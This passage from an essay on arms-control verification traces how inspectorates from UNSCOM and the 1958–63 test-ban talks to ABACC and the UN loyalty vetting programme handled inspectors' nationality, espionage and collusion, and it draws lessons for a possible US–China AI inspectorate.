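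Critics still thought UNMOVIC had too many Americans. When inspections resumed in November 2002, the Institute for Public Accuracy published a warning by Susan Wright, the editor of a book on biological disarmament. She cited Blix's statement that UNMOVIC had 30 American inspectors, more than from any other country. If the Americans were spying again, she argued, Iraq would have to choose between exposing its defences and giving Washington a pretext for war. Blix said he could not rule out spies on his team but would remove any he discovered.

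The figure of 30 means little without a total, and it does not show whom those inspectors really served. There was also little time to test the new system, because the inspectors left in March 2003, shortly before the United States and its allies invaded.

### What a balance of nationalities would have changed

In 1998 Iraq proposed that the permanent members of the Security Council participate equally in the inspections, but this would not have removed the equipment from the relay stations. The United States had supplied both the system and its technicians, who could have done the same work alongside any number of Russian and Chinese inspectors. A more balanced staff might even have given more intelligence services access to the inspections. UNSCOM officials told Crossette that Iraq had received advance warning of early inspections, apparently from Russians on the staff.

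Nationality probably mattered in two places. If Gellman's sources were right, the CIA relied on an American deputy chairman to keep headquarters from interfering, and it might not have dared to ask a Swede or a Brazilian. A maintenance crew from several countries would also have found it harder to hide what it was building. Choosing a deputy from another country and mixing the maintenance crew don't require equal numbers of each nationality across the whole staff. Someone in charge has to make sure that no single country controls both a piece of equipment and the people who check it.

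UNMOVIC's employment rules dealt with only part of this problem, because a technician on a UN contract can still install a device that a government has altered. Under New START, Russian escorts examined American inspectors' equipment when it arrived, but these were portable instruments that would leave with the team. Equipment that stays in place for years needs repeated checks, including after every repair, by people who understand it and do not answer to the country that supplied it. The same would apply to any monitoring devices that an AI inspectorate left in American or Chinese data centres.

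## Nationality quotas in the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963

In the nuclear test-ban talks that opened in Geneva in October 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to settle the inspectors' mix of nationalities by treaty before hiring anyone, whereas UNSCOM's mix depended largely on which governments lent it experts. The three governments argued over shares for more than two years and never hired any inspectors.

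The fullest account is Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), which is based on the conference records and interviews with American, British and UN officials. They interviewed no Soviet officials, so their claims about Soviet motives are largely inference.

A test ban needed inspectors mainly because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Earlier in 1958, scientists from both sides had recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts to record tremors and other signs of a test. If the records left doubt, a team would visit the site.

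### Who would run the control posts

Under the first Western plan, each post would have 61 people. The 32 technical and 8 communications staff would all be foreigners, while the 21 administrative and support staff could be locals. The network would have employed about 10,000 people, more than twice as many as the UN Secretariat.

The U.S. State Department's *Telegram Supnu 121 From Geneva* reproduces the Soviet plan of December 1958, which limited each post to 30 specialists. The head of the post and nearly all the specialists would be citizens of the host country. One or two "controllers" from the other side would seal the instruments, watch staff remove the records, and sign the reports, adding a dissent if they disagreed.

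In *Telegram Supnu 230 From Geneva*, the American negotiator James Wadsworth called the use of Soviet staff at control posts "self-inspection". Western delegates argued that if a post recorded a suspicious tremor, its Soviet staff could not be counted on to put the control organisation before their government. The US Atomic Energy Commission at one point held that no instrument operated by Soviet technicians could be reliable. But while Wadsworth was telling the conference that nobody could make the instruments tamperproof, an American scientific panel was proposing unmanned stations. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, exploited the contradiction.

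Tsarapkin said that under the Soviet plan each side would control the other. He pointed out that Westerners dominated the staff of the main international organisations, and said Moscow had no assurance that its nationals would get important jobs. The Soviet delegation also objected to international staff at posts in India, Sweden and Mexico, according to Papers Past's *Deadlock at Geneva*, a February 1959 newspaper report. Britain had just proposed giving neutral countries a considerable share of the places, a minister said in a written answer in Hansard (1959).

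Soviet delegates cited espionage more often than any other argument. Western delegates denied any intent to spy, but Jacobson and Stein report that the CIA counted a chance to "open up" the Soviet Union among the benefits of a test ban. The Soviet fear was therefore reasonable, even if nobody planned to put spies in the control posts.

### Dividing the staff into thirds

Both sides soon gave ground. By March 1959 the Soviet Union would accept four or five foreign controllers at each post. The American delegation suggested admitting a strictly limited number of locals, arguing that the host also had an interest in a post that worked properly (U.S. State Department's *Telegram Supnu 382 From Geneva*). The Western powers agreed to this in May. In July they proposed that a third of the staff be Soviet, a third American or British, and a third from other countries. The Soviet Union accepted this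 division in December, but only if the places for other countries were split equally among Western allies, Soviet allies and states in neither alliance.

At a post with 27 technical staff, nine would be Soviet, nine American or British and nine from elsewhere. Moscow feared that the organisation's administrator would fill the last nine places with Western allies, giving the West 18 of the 27. The Soviet formula would have produced 12 from each side and three from uncommitted states.

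The Western powers thought this too rigid because some countries did not fit any of the three groups and alliances could change. They also wanted to trust the administrator's judgment. In June 1960 Britain suggested filling the remaining third so that the two sides' interests stayed equally balanced. This would have met most of the Soviet concern without a quota for each group, but the Soviet Union did not accept it. The two sides also still disagreed about whether the head of a post must be a local or a foreigner.

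In October 1960 the three governments did agree on rules for individual staff. The administrator would give the host state advance notice of each person he meant to send, and the host could comment, though all three said that objections should be rare. The host could also insist that anyone who abused their privileges be replaced.

The same rules protected foreign staff from arrest while they worked at a post, but a host government had to give its own nationals immunity only for their official acts. The Soviet authorities could not lawfully have punished a Soviet technician for reporting a suspicious tremor, but they could have arrested the technician for something else. This made the divided loyalties that worried Washington more likely. Yet the limit on immunity came from the American draft, and Jacobson and Stein speculate that its drafters had the US Senate in mind.

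### Who would visit a suspicious site

The proposals for inspection teams changed even more. At first the West wanted permanent international teams that excluded nationals of the inspected state, a rule similar to the one the Chemical Weapons Convention later adopted for challenge inspections. The Soviet Union wanted local technicians with a few foreign controllers. By 1963 the West wanted the accusing side to lead each team and supply most of its experts, which was close to having the two sides inspect each other directly. American officials argued that this would make inspections more effective.

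The table shows the main formulas for posts and teams on the territory of the three nuclear powers. "Other side" means the Soviet Union for an inspection in the United States or Britain, and those two countries for an inspection in the Soviet Union.

| Proposal | Host nationals | Other side | Third countries | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts: West, 1958 | No technical staff | No fixed share | No fixed share | Foreigner |
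| Posts: Soviet Union, December 1958 | All except the controllers | 1 or 2 controllers | None | Host national |
| Posts: West, July 1959 | One third | One third | One third, chosen by the administrator | Foreigner |
| Posts: Soviet Union, December 1959 | One third | One third | One third, split equally between Western allies, Soviet allies and uncommitted states | Host national |
| Teams: Soviet Union, December 1958 | Technical and support staff | A few controllers | None | Not stated |
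| Teams: West, May 1960 | Observers only | Whole team | None | Other side |
| Teams: Soviet Union, by August 1961 | Half | Half | None | Not stated |
| Teams: United States, August 1961 | None | Half | Half, from uncommitted states | Other side |
| Teams: West, early 1963 | Observers only | More than half of the experts | The rest, from the international staff | Other side |

The American offer of August 1961 was a serious attempt to combine the two approaches. On the evening of the offer, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and the conference never discussed the American proposal.

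### Three administrators instead of one

By July 1960 the three governments had agreed that the control organisation would have a single administrator, probably from an uncommitted country. The administrator would have five deputies, two from each side and one from an uncommitted state.

On 21 March 1961 Tsarapkin withdrew Soviet support for this arrangement. He proposed replacing the administrator with a council of three, representing the Soviet Union and its allies, the Western powers and their allies, and the neutral states. Western delegates repeatedly asked whether the council would vote and whether it would have to be unanimous. Tsarapkin answered only that its members would "act in agreement".

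The idea, known as the troika, came from a quarrel over the UN. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first demanded three secretaries for the UN Secretariat in September 1960, after Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld outmanoeuvred the Soviet Union in the Congo, according to Time's *Russia*. In 1961 Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but "no neutral men", according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. Lippmann concluded that Khrushchev would accept international cooperation only if Moscow had a veto over administration as well as policy.

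The Western powers had already accepted some vetoes. All three nuclear powers would have to agree on the choice of administrator, and in 1961 the West offered to apply the same rule to the size of the budget. Those decisions come up once a year or less, but a veto inside the secretariat would also have covered daily work, such as sending a plane to collect air samples or a team to the site of a tremor. The Soviet member could have held up an inspection in Siberia without breaking the treaty by withholding consent, and the neutral member could not have broken the deadlock. An AI inspectorate run jointly by the United States and China would carry the same risk.

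Moscow had a legitimate grievance, because it had been in a permanent minority in the early UN. In August 1961 the United States offered a milder remedy, under which any seven of the eleven members of the organisation's governing commission could dismiss the administrator. The commission would have four Western members, four from the Soviet side and three from uncommitted states, so either side could remove an administrator if all three uncommitted members agreed. The conference never discussed the package that included this offer.

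It is hard to know how much the troika mattered to Khrushchev in the test-ban talks. The Soviet Union had accepted a single administrator until Tsarapkin demanded the troika, and Jacobson and Stein think it must already have been preparing its new tests by then. The demand may have been a way to stall, but it was also consistent with the fear of powerful administrators that Soviet delegates had shown from the start.

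### The neutrals in Korea

In February 1959, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, complained in *Telegram 1165 to Geneva* that the Soviets wanted "the Korean type of inspection system which we know to be futile". He meant the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, which the 1953 armistice created to inspect ports of entry and investigate reported violations in both halves of Korea.

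The armistice counted a country as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in the war. According to Jonsson, the American-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. If the four members split along those lines, neither side had a majority.

In 1954 the Swedish member reported that no inspections had taken place in North Korea "for many months", and the next year Sweden recommended abolishing the commission (Papers Past's *Arms Inspection In Korea*). By May 1956 only three teams remained on each side, according to Papers Past's *Korean Truce Supervision*.

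On 31 May 1956 the UN Command suspended the commission's work in the South, arguing that the other side had not kept to the agreement (U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*). The northern side offered to accept a temporary withdrawal if it could still occasionally send inspectors south. The UN Command refused, according to Papers Past's *Expulsion in Korea*. The commission survived, but its inspections ended that year. Most of this evidence comes from the American government and from newspapers in New Zealand, which had fought on the UN side, so the northern case is largely missing.

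In Korea, then, "neutral" mostly meant nominated by one side. Even a Swiss history published by the documentary centre Dodis describes Switzerland and Sweden as neutral representatives of the southern side. That does not prove their officers were biased, and Sweden's complaints about the North may have been accurate. But the complaints also suited Washington, so they are poor evidence of independence.

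The eight uncommitted states that joined the disarmament negotiations in 1962 were evidently not all following one side's orders. That November, they split over a Western resolution in the UN General Assembly calling for a test ban with international verification. Brazil, India, Mexico and Sweden voted for it, while Burma, Ethiopia, Nigeria and the United Arab Republic abstained.

However, a government's votes reveal little about an individual engineer of that nationality. Khrushchev was right that a neutral country can produce a partial inspector, but he offered no proof that every inspector must be partial. Negotiators based the staffing formulas on nationality because they could agree on how to count it. The agreed rule for choosing the administrator was more useful because it required both sides to accept the same person. In Korea, by contrast, each side had accepted only its own nominees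 as neutral.

### Three inspections a year or seven

At first the Soviet Union wanted a veto over every on-site inspection. It later offered to give up the veto if the West accepted a fixed number of inspections a year. A small inspection quota would limit what foreigners could see, whatever their nationality.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, insisted in May 1959 that the number of inspections was a political matter unrelated to how many suspicious tremors occurred, according to *Telegram From Secretary of State Herter to the Department of State*. The West first asked for 20 inspections a year and later came down to 12, but Moscow held to three. "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom," Khrushchev said, according to another Time article.

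In late 1961 Moscow withdrew even its offer of three inspections a year. It offered two or three again in December 1962, apparently because of a misunderstanding. Two months earlier, President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had urged a Soviet scientist to get Moscow to accept a small number again, so that Washington could lower its own demand. Khrushchev seems to have concluded that three would be enough, and said he had persuaded his ministers on that basis. Washington was then asking for eight to ten. Khrushchev later said he felt betrayed and could not ask his colleagues for another concession.

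Khrushchev's offer required inspectors to fly in Soviet aircraft with Soviet crews and covered windows, and barred them from carrying cameras. Kennedy agreed to reasonable precautions and promised that the United States would not use inspections to gather other intelligence.

In February 1963 Washington lowered its demand to seven inspections a year. William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, had argued that a state must save one or two inspections for the end of the year to deter late cheating. With a quota of three, it could use only one for most of the year. Wiesner thought five would be enough. Daley calls both sides' numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and the disagreement among Kennedy's advisers supports that view.

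A compromise on five inspections might still have failed. The Soviet Union refused to discuss how inspectors would work until the West accepted its number, and the West would not settle on a number until it knew those details. Kennedy also faced opposition at home. Senator Hubert Humphrey told other delegations that the Senate would reject a treaty with only three inspections. In March an American seismologist told Congress that the proposed system would generally miss explosions below one kiloton in granite and below 20 kilotons in loose sediment.

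By then the quarrel over control posts was mostly over, because the West had agreed in January 1963 that each country could run its own, supplemented by a few sealed automatic stations. American officials had once called a similar Soviet plan self-inspection, but detection from a distance had since improved. Time reported that in May 1962 American instruments had clearly picked up a French underground test in the Sahara from more than 5,000 miles away.

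The treaty the three governments signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could monitor the others with its own instruments. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris spread beyond the country's borders. Identifying those tests could require a visit, and the governments had not agreed on how many visits to allow or how to conduct them. The treaty created no inspectorate, so it needed no formula for staffing one.

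## Brazil and Argentina inspecting each other

In 1991, Brazil and Argentina founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which checks that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons. In doing so, they settled how rivals could share an inspectorate, which the test-ban negotiators never did. ABACC is the closest existing example of a two-country inspectorate with its own staff.

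Brazil and Argentina had both run secret nuclear programmes and rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Dunlap's University of Chicago dissertation describes a contest for influence between them that was most intense under the military governments of the mid-1960s to mid-1980s. Each country doubted that the other's nuclear programme was peaceful, according to Brigagao and Fonrouge.

The rivalry had eased a good deal before the inspections began. The two countries' military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and the elected governments that followed in 1983 and 1985 went further, as Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* recounts. Brazilian officials visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentine experts saw Brazil's plant at Iperó a few months later.

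Marco Marzo, then a Brazilian officer of ABACC and later its head, said in a talk in Israel in the mid-1990s that during 1990 the technical staff expected party-on-party inspection, in which each country's nuclear energy commission would inspect the other country. They heard about a joint agency only towards the end of that year. ISIS, a Washington research institute, published the talk as *Afternoon Session*.

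### The crossing rule

The founding treaty kept part of the original plan. Under Article XIII, Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones, according to the Portuguese text published by FUNAG (1991), a foundation attached to Brazil's foreign ministry. The OPCW's rule for challenge inspections, by contrast, keeps the accusing state's nationals off the team.

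Inspectors from each country inspect the other's facilities, which ABACC describes as a way to keep results impartial. An Argentine inspector has no patriotic reason to shield Brazil and some reason to inspect it closely. Marzo said that inspectors were proud to represent their country and knew how bad it would be for them if the other country built a bomb.

The Argentine government nominates candidates to inspect Brazilian sites, such as a fuel factory, for ABACC. The agency's governing Commission, which has two members from each country, decides who goes on the list of inspectors, and its secretariat picks people from the list for each visit. The treaty gives Brazil no separate right to object to an inspector, so Brazil can try to stop a nomination only through its two Commission members.

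While on duty, the inspector answers only to the secretariat, and afterwards returns to a job in Argentina's nuclear industry. When Marzo spoke, the agency paid travel and daily expenses, and the inspector's own country paid the salary.

The next table gives figures from ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

| 2024 | In Argentina | In Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality of the inspectors | Brazilian | Argentine |
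| Inspectors on the list | 53 | 47 |
| Inspectors called in that year | 27 | 28 |
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Of these, unannounced | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days on site | 156 | 387 |

The work took 1,222 inspector-days, including preparation and report writing. That is about 22 days for each person called in, so most of them spend most of the year working for their usual employers. The list is fairly stable, with 98 names in 2025, and ten new Argentine inspectors took the agency's general course in October 2026, according to ABACC.

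The two countries have the same rights but do not receive the same amount of inspection. In 2024, Brazil had half as many facilities as Argentina but more than twice as many inspector-days, partly because inspectors were at the Angra 2 power plant almost continuously from April to September for a transfer of spent fuel.

Drawing inspectors from industry gives the agency people who know the machinery. Marzo said the agency tried to send inspectors in pairs, one a specialist in nuclear accounting and the other in the type of plant they were visiting. The accountant would concentrate on the books and measurements, while the plant specialist would look for undeclared design changes.

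### Pairs at headquarters

ABACC's secretariat in Rio de Janeiro has 12 professional members, six from each country. The most senior Brazilian and the most senior Argentine alternate as Secretary every year. The treaty gave the first turn to the Argentine because the headquarters is in Brazil. In *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda*, Argentina's and Brazil's ambassadors to the UN, Tropepi and Danese (2025), write that one official from each country leads each technical section.

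These pairs make surprise inspections possible. Marzo and an Argentine colleague shared responsibility for planning. Before an unannounced visit to Brazil's enrichment plant, the Argentine told Marzo only that it would happen within about four weeks, and Marzo learned nothing more until it was over. The inspectors needed no visa to enter Brazil, and the plant's operator could delay them for two hours at most. The agency also sent samples from each country's plants to laboratories in the other.

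The Commission has an even number of members, and the treaty has no rule for breaking ties. In theory, two Brazilian members could block a finding against Brazil, much as one member of the Soviet troika could have blocked an inspection. But the secretariat chooses and sends inspectors without asking the Commission to approve each visit. If one country seriously breaches the treaty, the other may suspend or end it.

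Marzo described one case in which a plant's operator refused to give inspectors some information. The secretariat informed the Commission. The Commission member from that country's foreign ministry told the minister, who told the president. The president ordered the operator's superiors to cooperate, and the agency had the information within a week. Marzo contrasted this with the IAEA, whose Board might not meet for three months. The speed depended on the president wanting the inspections to succeed.

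### Working with the IAEA

In December 1991 Brazil, Argentina and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in March 1994. IAEA inspectors check the same plants as ABACC inspectors. Brazil and Argentina can refuse IAEA inspectors, through ABACC, as freely as other states can.

The *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) requires ABACC to send the IAEA all its inspection reports, but the IAEA must also make its own measurements. Each agency must reach "its own independent conclusions" while avoiding unnecessary duplication. When both want samples of nuclear material, they take them together from the same randomly chosen items. A committee of the two governments and the two agencies meets at least once a year to review the arrangement.

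Marzo thought that independence and efficiency conflicted. In the early years, five or six inspectors from ABACC and the IAEA might crowd into a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of material. IAEA inspectors insisted on bringing their own measuring instruments from Vienna, although they borrowed ABACC's when theirs broke.

The two agencies now cooperate much more closely, carrying out joint inspections and sharing surveillance equipment. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 cameras installed in the two countries in 2024. Sharing saves money, but anyone who managed to tamper with a shared camera could mislead both agencies.

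### The panels at Resende

The worst public dispute was between Brazil and the IAEA. In April 2004, IAEA inspectors visited an enrichment plant that Brazil was building at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and could not see many of the centrifuge parts. The Arms Control Association reported that they had to stay near the plant and monitor the uranium going in and out.

Brazil said it was protecting its technology from industrial competitors. Officials told Terra Daily that magnets held up both ends of each centrifuge, so neither end touched an axle, and that they believed no other country had managed this. They claimed their process was at least 25 percent more efficient than others, according to Energy Daily. Brazil had put similar panels in front of the centrifuges at an earlier pilot plant, and officials said inspectors had accepted them there.

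A senior Brazilian diplomat argued that seeing the centrifuges was "not indispensable", according to Latin American Studies' *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility*. Inspectors could instead measure the uranium entering and leaving the machines and run sensitive tests on the surroundings.

The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* explains the weakness of that method. Some uranium always gets stuck in the equipment, so the amounts going in and coming out never match exactly. The difference is minor at a small pilot plant but could be considerable at one the size of Resende, where inspectors would have to judge whether the missing uranium was stuck in the equipment or had been diverted.

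The Wisconsin Project also suspected that Brazil was really hiding where its centrifuge design came from, noting that Brazil had arrested a former employee of a German centrifuge company in 1996. The arrest is suggestive but falls well short of proof. Even if the suspicion was right, Brazil could have hidden an embarrassing purchase without diverting any uranium.

In October 2004 Brazil let inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves while panels still covered other parts. This helped because inspectors could see from the pipes where uranium could enter or leave the system. MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004) reports that the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle in late November. The IAEA then ended the dispute by accepting an inspection plan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*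 (2005). The settlement left some of the plant hidden. Brazil opened the plant in May 2006, Morrison writes.

Panels hide a machine from inspectors of every nationality, so Brazil did not have to argue about who was on the team. The compromise also relied on inspectors being able to weigh uranium and notice when some is missing. A similar check would not reveal that somebody had copied an AI model and taken the copy away, because the original would still be there.

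### Whether friendly governments could collude

When two governments on good terms inspect each other using their own nationals, they may become less thorough. Under New START, fear of retaliation discouraged unfair refusals of inspectors. Between friendly governments, reciprocity could instead encourage leniency, because an Argentine team that overlooked a discrepancy in Brazil might expect Brazilian inspectors to do the same in Argentina.

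This worry is greater because ABACC's inspectors, like UNSCOM's borrowed experts, depend on employers at home. An inspector who embarrassed the other country just as the two governments were planning a joint project might suffer for it later at work. Having each country's nationals inspect the other country produces strict inspectors only as long as their own government wants strict inspections.

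The inspectors' jobs at home also create a risk of espionage, since a specialist may inspect a foreign plant one week and return to a similar plant at home the next. The treaty forbids inspectors to reveal what they learn, even after they stop working as inspectors. But each country punishes its own nationals, so Brazil would have to rely on Argentina to punish an Argentine inspector who leaked a Brazilian secret.

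When an audience member asked whether the two governments tried to manipulate the agency, Marzo reported never having felt any pressure and thought both wanted to show the world they were serious. Marzo also argued that the two countries' nuclear community was so small, and so involved in ABACC, that a secret project would be hard to hide. That may be true, but people who know each other well may also find it awkward to accuse each other.

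The better answer to the collusion objection is that the IAEA also inspects both countries. To hide a diversion together, Brazil and Argentina would have to deceive inspectors from other countries who make their own measurements. At Resende it was the IAEA that publicly pressed for more access. Argentina may have been satisfied with what it already knew, or may not have wanted to set a precedent for its own enrichment plant. Other countries did not have to work out which, because they could rely on the IAEA's inspectors.

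The IAEA's inspections are a limited second check because the IAEA takes ABACC's work into account when deciding how much to inspect, and neither agency can easily find undeclared sites. Marzo expected both countries to refuse if the IAEA asked to visit a factory that made centrifuges but never held nuclear material.

Two governments can also agree on exemptions that suit them both. The 1991 treaty lets either country suspend inspections of nuclear material while the material is powering a submarine. The agreement with the IAEA allows a similar exemption, but the country must first tell the IAEA and make an arrangement with it, and must keep it informed of the total amount of material involved.

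### What the United States and China lack

ABACC's Argentine secretary, Antonio Oliveira, suggested in an interview with IPS that the model could help India and Pakistan, the two Koreas or the Middle East. In 2025 Tropepi and Danese still described ABACC's reciprocal inspections as without parallel in the world, which suggests that few rivals are in a position to copy them.

Brazil and Argentina were already becoming friendly when they set up their mutual nuclear inspections. In a joint declaration reproduced by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, they called their earlier visits to each other's enrichment plants "clear evidence" of mutual confidence. That confidence predated the inspections, though the inspections may have strengthened it. By contrast, the United States and China have only recently agreed to hold talks about AI, and neither has shown the other its most sensitive laboratories.

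By 1985, elected civilians had replaced military rulers in both Brazil and Argentina. This probably made mutual inspection easier, although the generals had signed the first cooperation agreement. The United States and China have not been through a similar political change together, and China's leaders, though civilians, do not face competitive elections.

The two nuclear programmes were also fairly evenly matched. Each country was developing its own enrichment technology, and when Marzo spoke, ABACC was checking 37 sites in Argentina and 30 in Brazil. American and Chinese AI developers are less evenly matched, and whichever side is ahead in a technique has more to lose by showing it to the other.

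Finally, the IAEA was already inspecting nuclear plants around the world when ABACC began, but AI has no such agency. The United States and China are less likely than Brazil and Argentina to cover for each other out of friendship, but they might both want to hide from everyone else that they had exceeded a limit. If they inspected only each other, other countries would have no independent way to find out.

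## How governments have vetted and directed international staff

Brazil and Argentina can each send nationals they already trust to inspect the other. But an international civil servant is supposed to obey no government, so it is hard to say who should judge that person's loyalty, or to whom the loyalty is owed. The American government investigated its nationals at the UN and told the UN about its doubts, while the Soviet government chose which of its citizens went, lent them for a few years and then called them home.

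### The American loyalty board

In June 1952 an American verbatim reporter at the UN refused to answer some of a federal grand jury's questions, citing the constitutional right against self-incrimination. UN officials then questioned the reporter about a 1946 job application, according to a tribunal judgment published by the United Nations. The reporter again refused to answer some questions, and Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed the reporter for serious misconduct.

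A commission of jurists advised UN Secretary-General Trygve Lie not to employ any American he had reasonable grounds to suspect of espionage or subversion against the United States. It added that the US government should give him the information he needed to decide. In its *Circular airgram* of February 1953, the State Department welcomed this advice as the first "impartial and responsible pronouncement" that he could and should remove such people.

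President Truman had already acted on the advice by issuing *Executive Order 10422* (Office of the Federal Register, 1953), which required an investigation of every American whom the UN employed or was considering hiring. Other international organisations could join the arrangement by agreement. Under the version in force from June 1953, investigators searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence and congressional committees, and the FBI fully investigated internationally recruited staff who would serve more than 90 days.

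If the FBI found derogatory information, the case went to the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board, whose members were American civil servants. The Board decided whether there was "a reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the American government. It sent its opinion through the State Department to the head of the organisation, who was free to ignore it.

The Board's test was not a very good way to tell whether an American took instructions from a government. Someone who reported to Washington every week could pass it, and people could fail without ever having taken an instruction from Moscow.

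The accused could bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, but the Board could withhold evidence on security grounds. It could also send derogatory information to the UN before holding a hearing.

### Twenty-one dismissals

The Board had little to do with the first major dispute. In November 1953, Lie's successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, reported that he had not yet received any of its opinions (United Nations, 1953). The US government had sent him other information, such as criminal convictions unrelated to subversion. A few other governments had also sent derogatory information about staff.

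By then the UN Administrative Tribunal, which heard staff complaints, had ruled on the cases of 21 Americans who had lost their jobs. It upheld nine of the ten dismissals from temporary posts but ruled for all ten people whose permanent contracts the UN had ended. It sent the last case, the verbatim reporter's, back to an appeals board. The results therefore split almost entirely by type of contract. The UN could dismiss permanent employees only for specific reasons, and the tribunal held that one of these, "unsatisfactory services", did not cover conduct outside work.

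The tribunal ordered the UN to reinstate four of the 11 staff who had won their cases. Hammarskjöld declined, as the tribunal's statute allowed, so the tribunal awarded them money instead. The 11 awards came to $170,730, plus back pay and, in one case, pension rights. A US Senate subcommittee opened hearings on why people who had refused to answer its questions could receive such sums.

In December 1953 the General Assembly considered a request for $179,420 to cover the awards and asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether it could refuse to pay (United Nations, 1953). In its July 1954 opinion, *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal*, the court held that the Assembly could not refuse on any grounds.

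Hammarskjöld also asked for wider powers to dismiss staff and for a ban on political activities other than voting, unless he authorised them. He wrote that his proposals had nothing to do with any particular time or country, which is hard to fully believe because the same report dealt at length with investigations of Americans.

### The UNESCO cases

The Loyalty Board caused a more direct conflict at UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency in Paris. The International Court of Justice's *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* (1956) describes the case of Peter Duberg, an American on a fixed-term contract. He ignored two American questionnaires and in July 1954 refused, for reasons of conscience, to appear before the Board at the American embassy.

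A week earlier UNESCO's Director-General, Luther Evans, an American, had promised to renew expiring contracts for staff who met the required standards and whose services UNESCO needed. But he refused to renew Duberg's. Evans wrote that Duberg had passed up a chance of "dispelling suspicions" and had therefore fallen short of the integrity UNESCO required. He did not question Duberg's competence. In effect, Evans treated a refusal to answer to a government as a failure of international integrity, although the UN Charter forbids staff to answer to governments.

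Duberg and three colleagues won their cases at the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which also hears complaints from UNESCO staff. The tribunal held that a Director-General was not allowed to help carry out one member state's policy against staff. UNESCO challenged the rulings at the International Court of Justice. According to the court's summary, its judges decided by ten votes to three that the tribunal had been entitled to hear the cases and that its rulings stood. They declined, by nine votes to four, to say whether the tribunal could rule on how a Director-General should deal with a member state.

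### How the programme ended

David Ozonoff, an American doctor, went through months of investigation in 1970 before the World Health Organization (WHO) hired him to write a monograph. He wanted to work there again without another check. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the US order requiring these checks violated freedom of speech when applied to people seeking jobs at the WHO. The order's list of suspicious activities included "advocacy of revolution", which could cover support for peaceful but far-reaching change. The judges noted that the WHO apparently had no such vetting arrangement with any other country.

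William Hinton, a farmer who wrote books about China, won a broader victory two years later. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had hired him three times to work on a grasslands project in Inner Mongolia, with clearance each time. His 1983 clearance took about 20 months. The organisation did not offer him a job that year, and he returned to the project as an employee of the Chinese government. In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania struck down the whole order and barred its enforcement. But the Board's rules were still in the 2012 Code of Federal Regulations.

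The judge also quoted testimony to Congress that, as of 1963, only one person had lost a job on loyalty grounds. But the UN did not put Americans on its payroll until the investigations into them were complete, and in "many instances" it decided not to hire the applicant. The programme therefore probably mainly affected people who were never hired, and they had no contract to defend before a tribunal. A government that controlled the vetting of AI inspectors could exclude a candidate in the same way, by never finishing the check.

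In Hinton's case, the government argued that an organisation might put a disloyal American on a "balanced" team and wrongly assume that the person fairly represented American interests. This argument bears directly on inspection teams. The judge thought it equated loyalty with political orthodoxy. It also contradicts the UN system's standard, quoted in *An American Paradox* (Boel, 2019), that international civil servants "are not, in any sense, representatives of Governments".

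### Officials on loan from Moscow

The Soviet Union had less need for a loyalty board because it rarely let its citizens make a career at the UN. Most were on secondment and had a job in the Soviet government to return to. Under the rules that Hammarskjöld announced in 1953, seconded officials received fixed-term contracts of up to five years, with no expectation of renewal. These contracts gave the UN a legitimate way to borrow specialists, but they also let a government replace anyone it no longer trusted.

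Moscow nominated Soviet candidates for UN jobs and required many of those hired to hand over part of their salaries. In 1985 the US Senate's intelligence committee estimated that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers. The estimate came from a rival government, but it had some basis. In 1978 an American jury had convicted two Soviet UN employees, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, of espionage for trying to buy secrets about anti-submarine warfare from a US Navy officer who was working with the FBI.

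Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet official in the Secretariat, defected in the same year after Moscow called him home for consultations. He later revealed that he had already been passing information to the CIA. He had risen through the Soviet foreign ministry, and Moscow had chosen him for the post, so a government's own selection did not guarantee that an official would serve it.

In a later case, Vladimir Yakimetz wanted to stay at the UN against Moscow's wishes. He had joined in 1977 as a Russian translator and later moved to programme planning. In February 1983, while on secondment, he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet government service. The UN barred him from its buildings and put him on leave with full pay. His supervisor wanted to keep him, but Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar did not renew his contract when it expired in December.

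Yakimetz argued that a General Assembly resolution entitled him, after more than five years of good service, to "every reasonable consideration" for a permanent post. The UN tribunal ruled against him in 1984. It held that a seconded official could not expect further employment without the consent of everyone involved, including the government that had lent him, and it accepted that the Secretary-General had given the case proper consideration.

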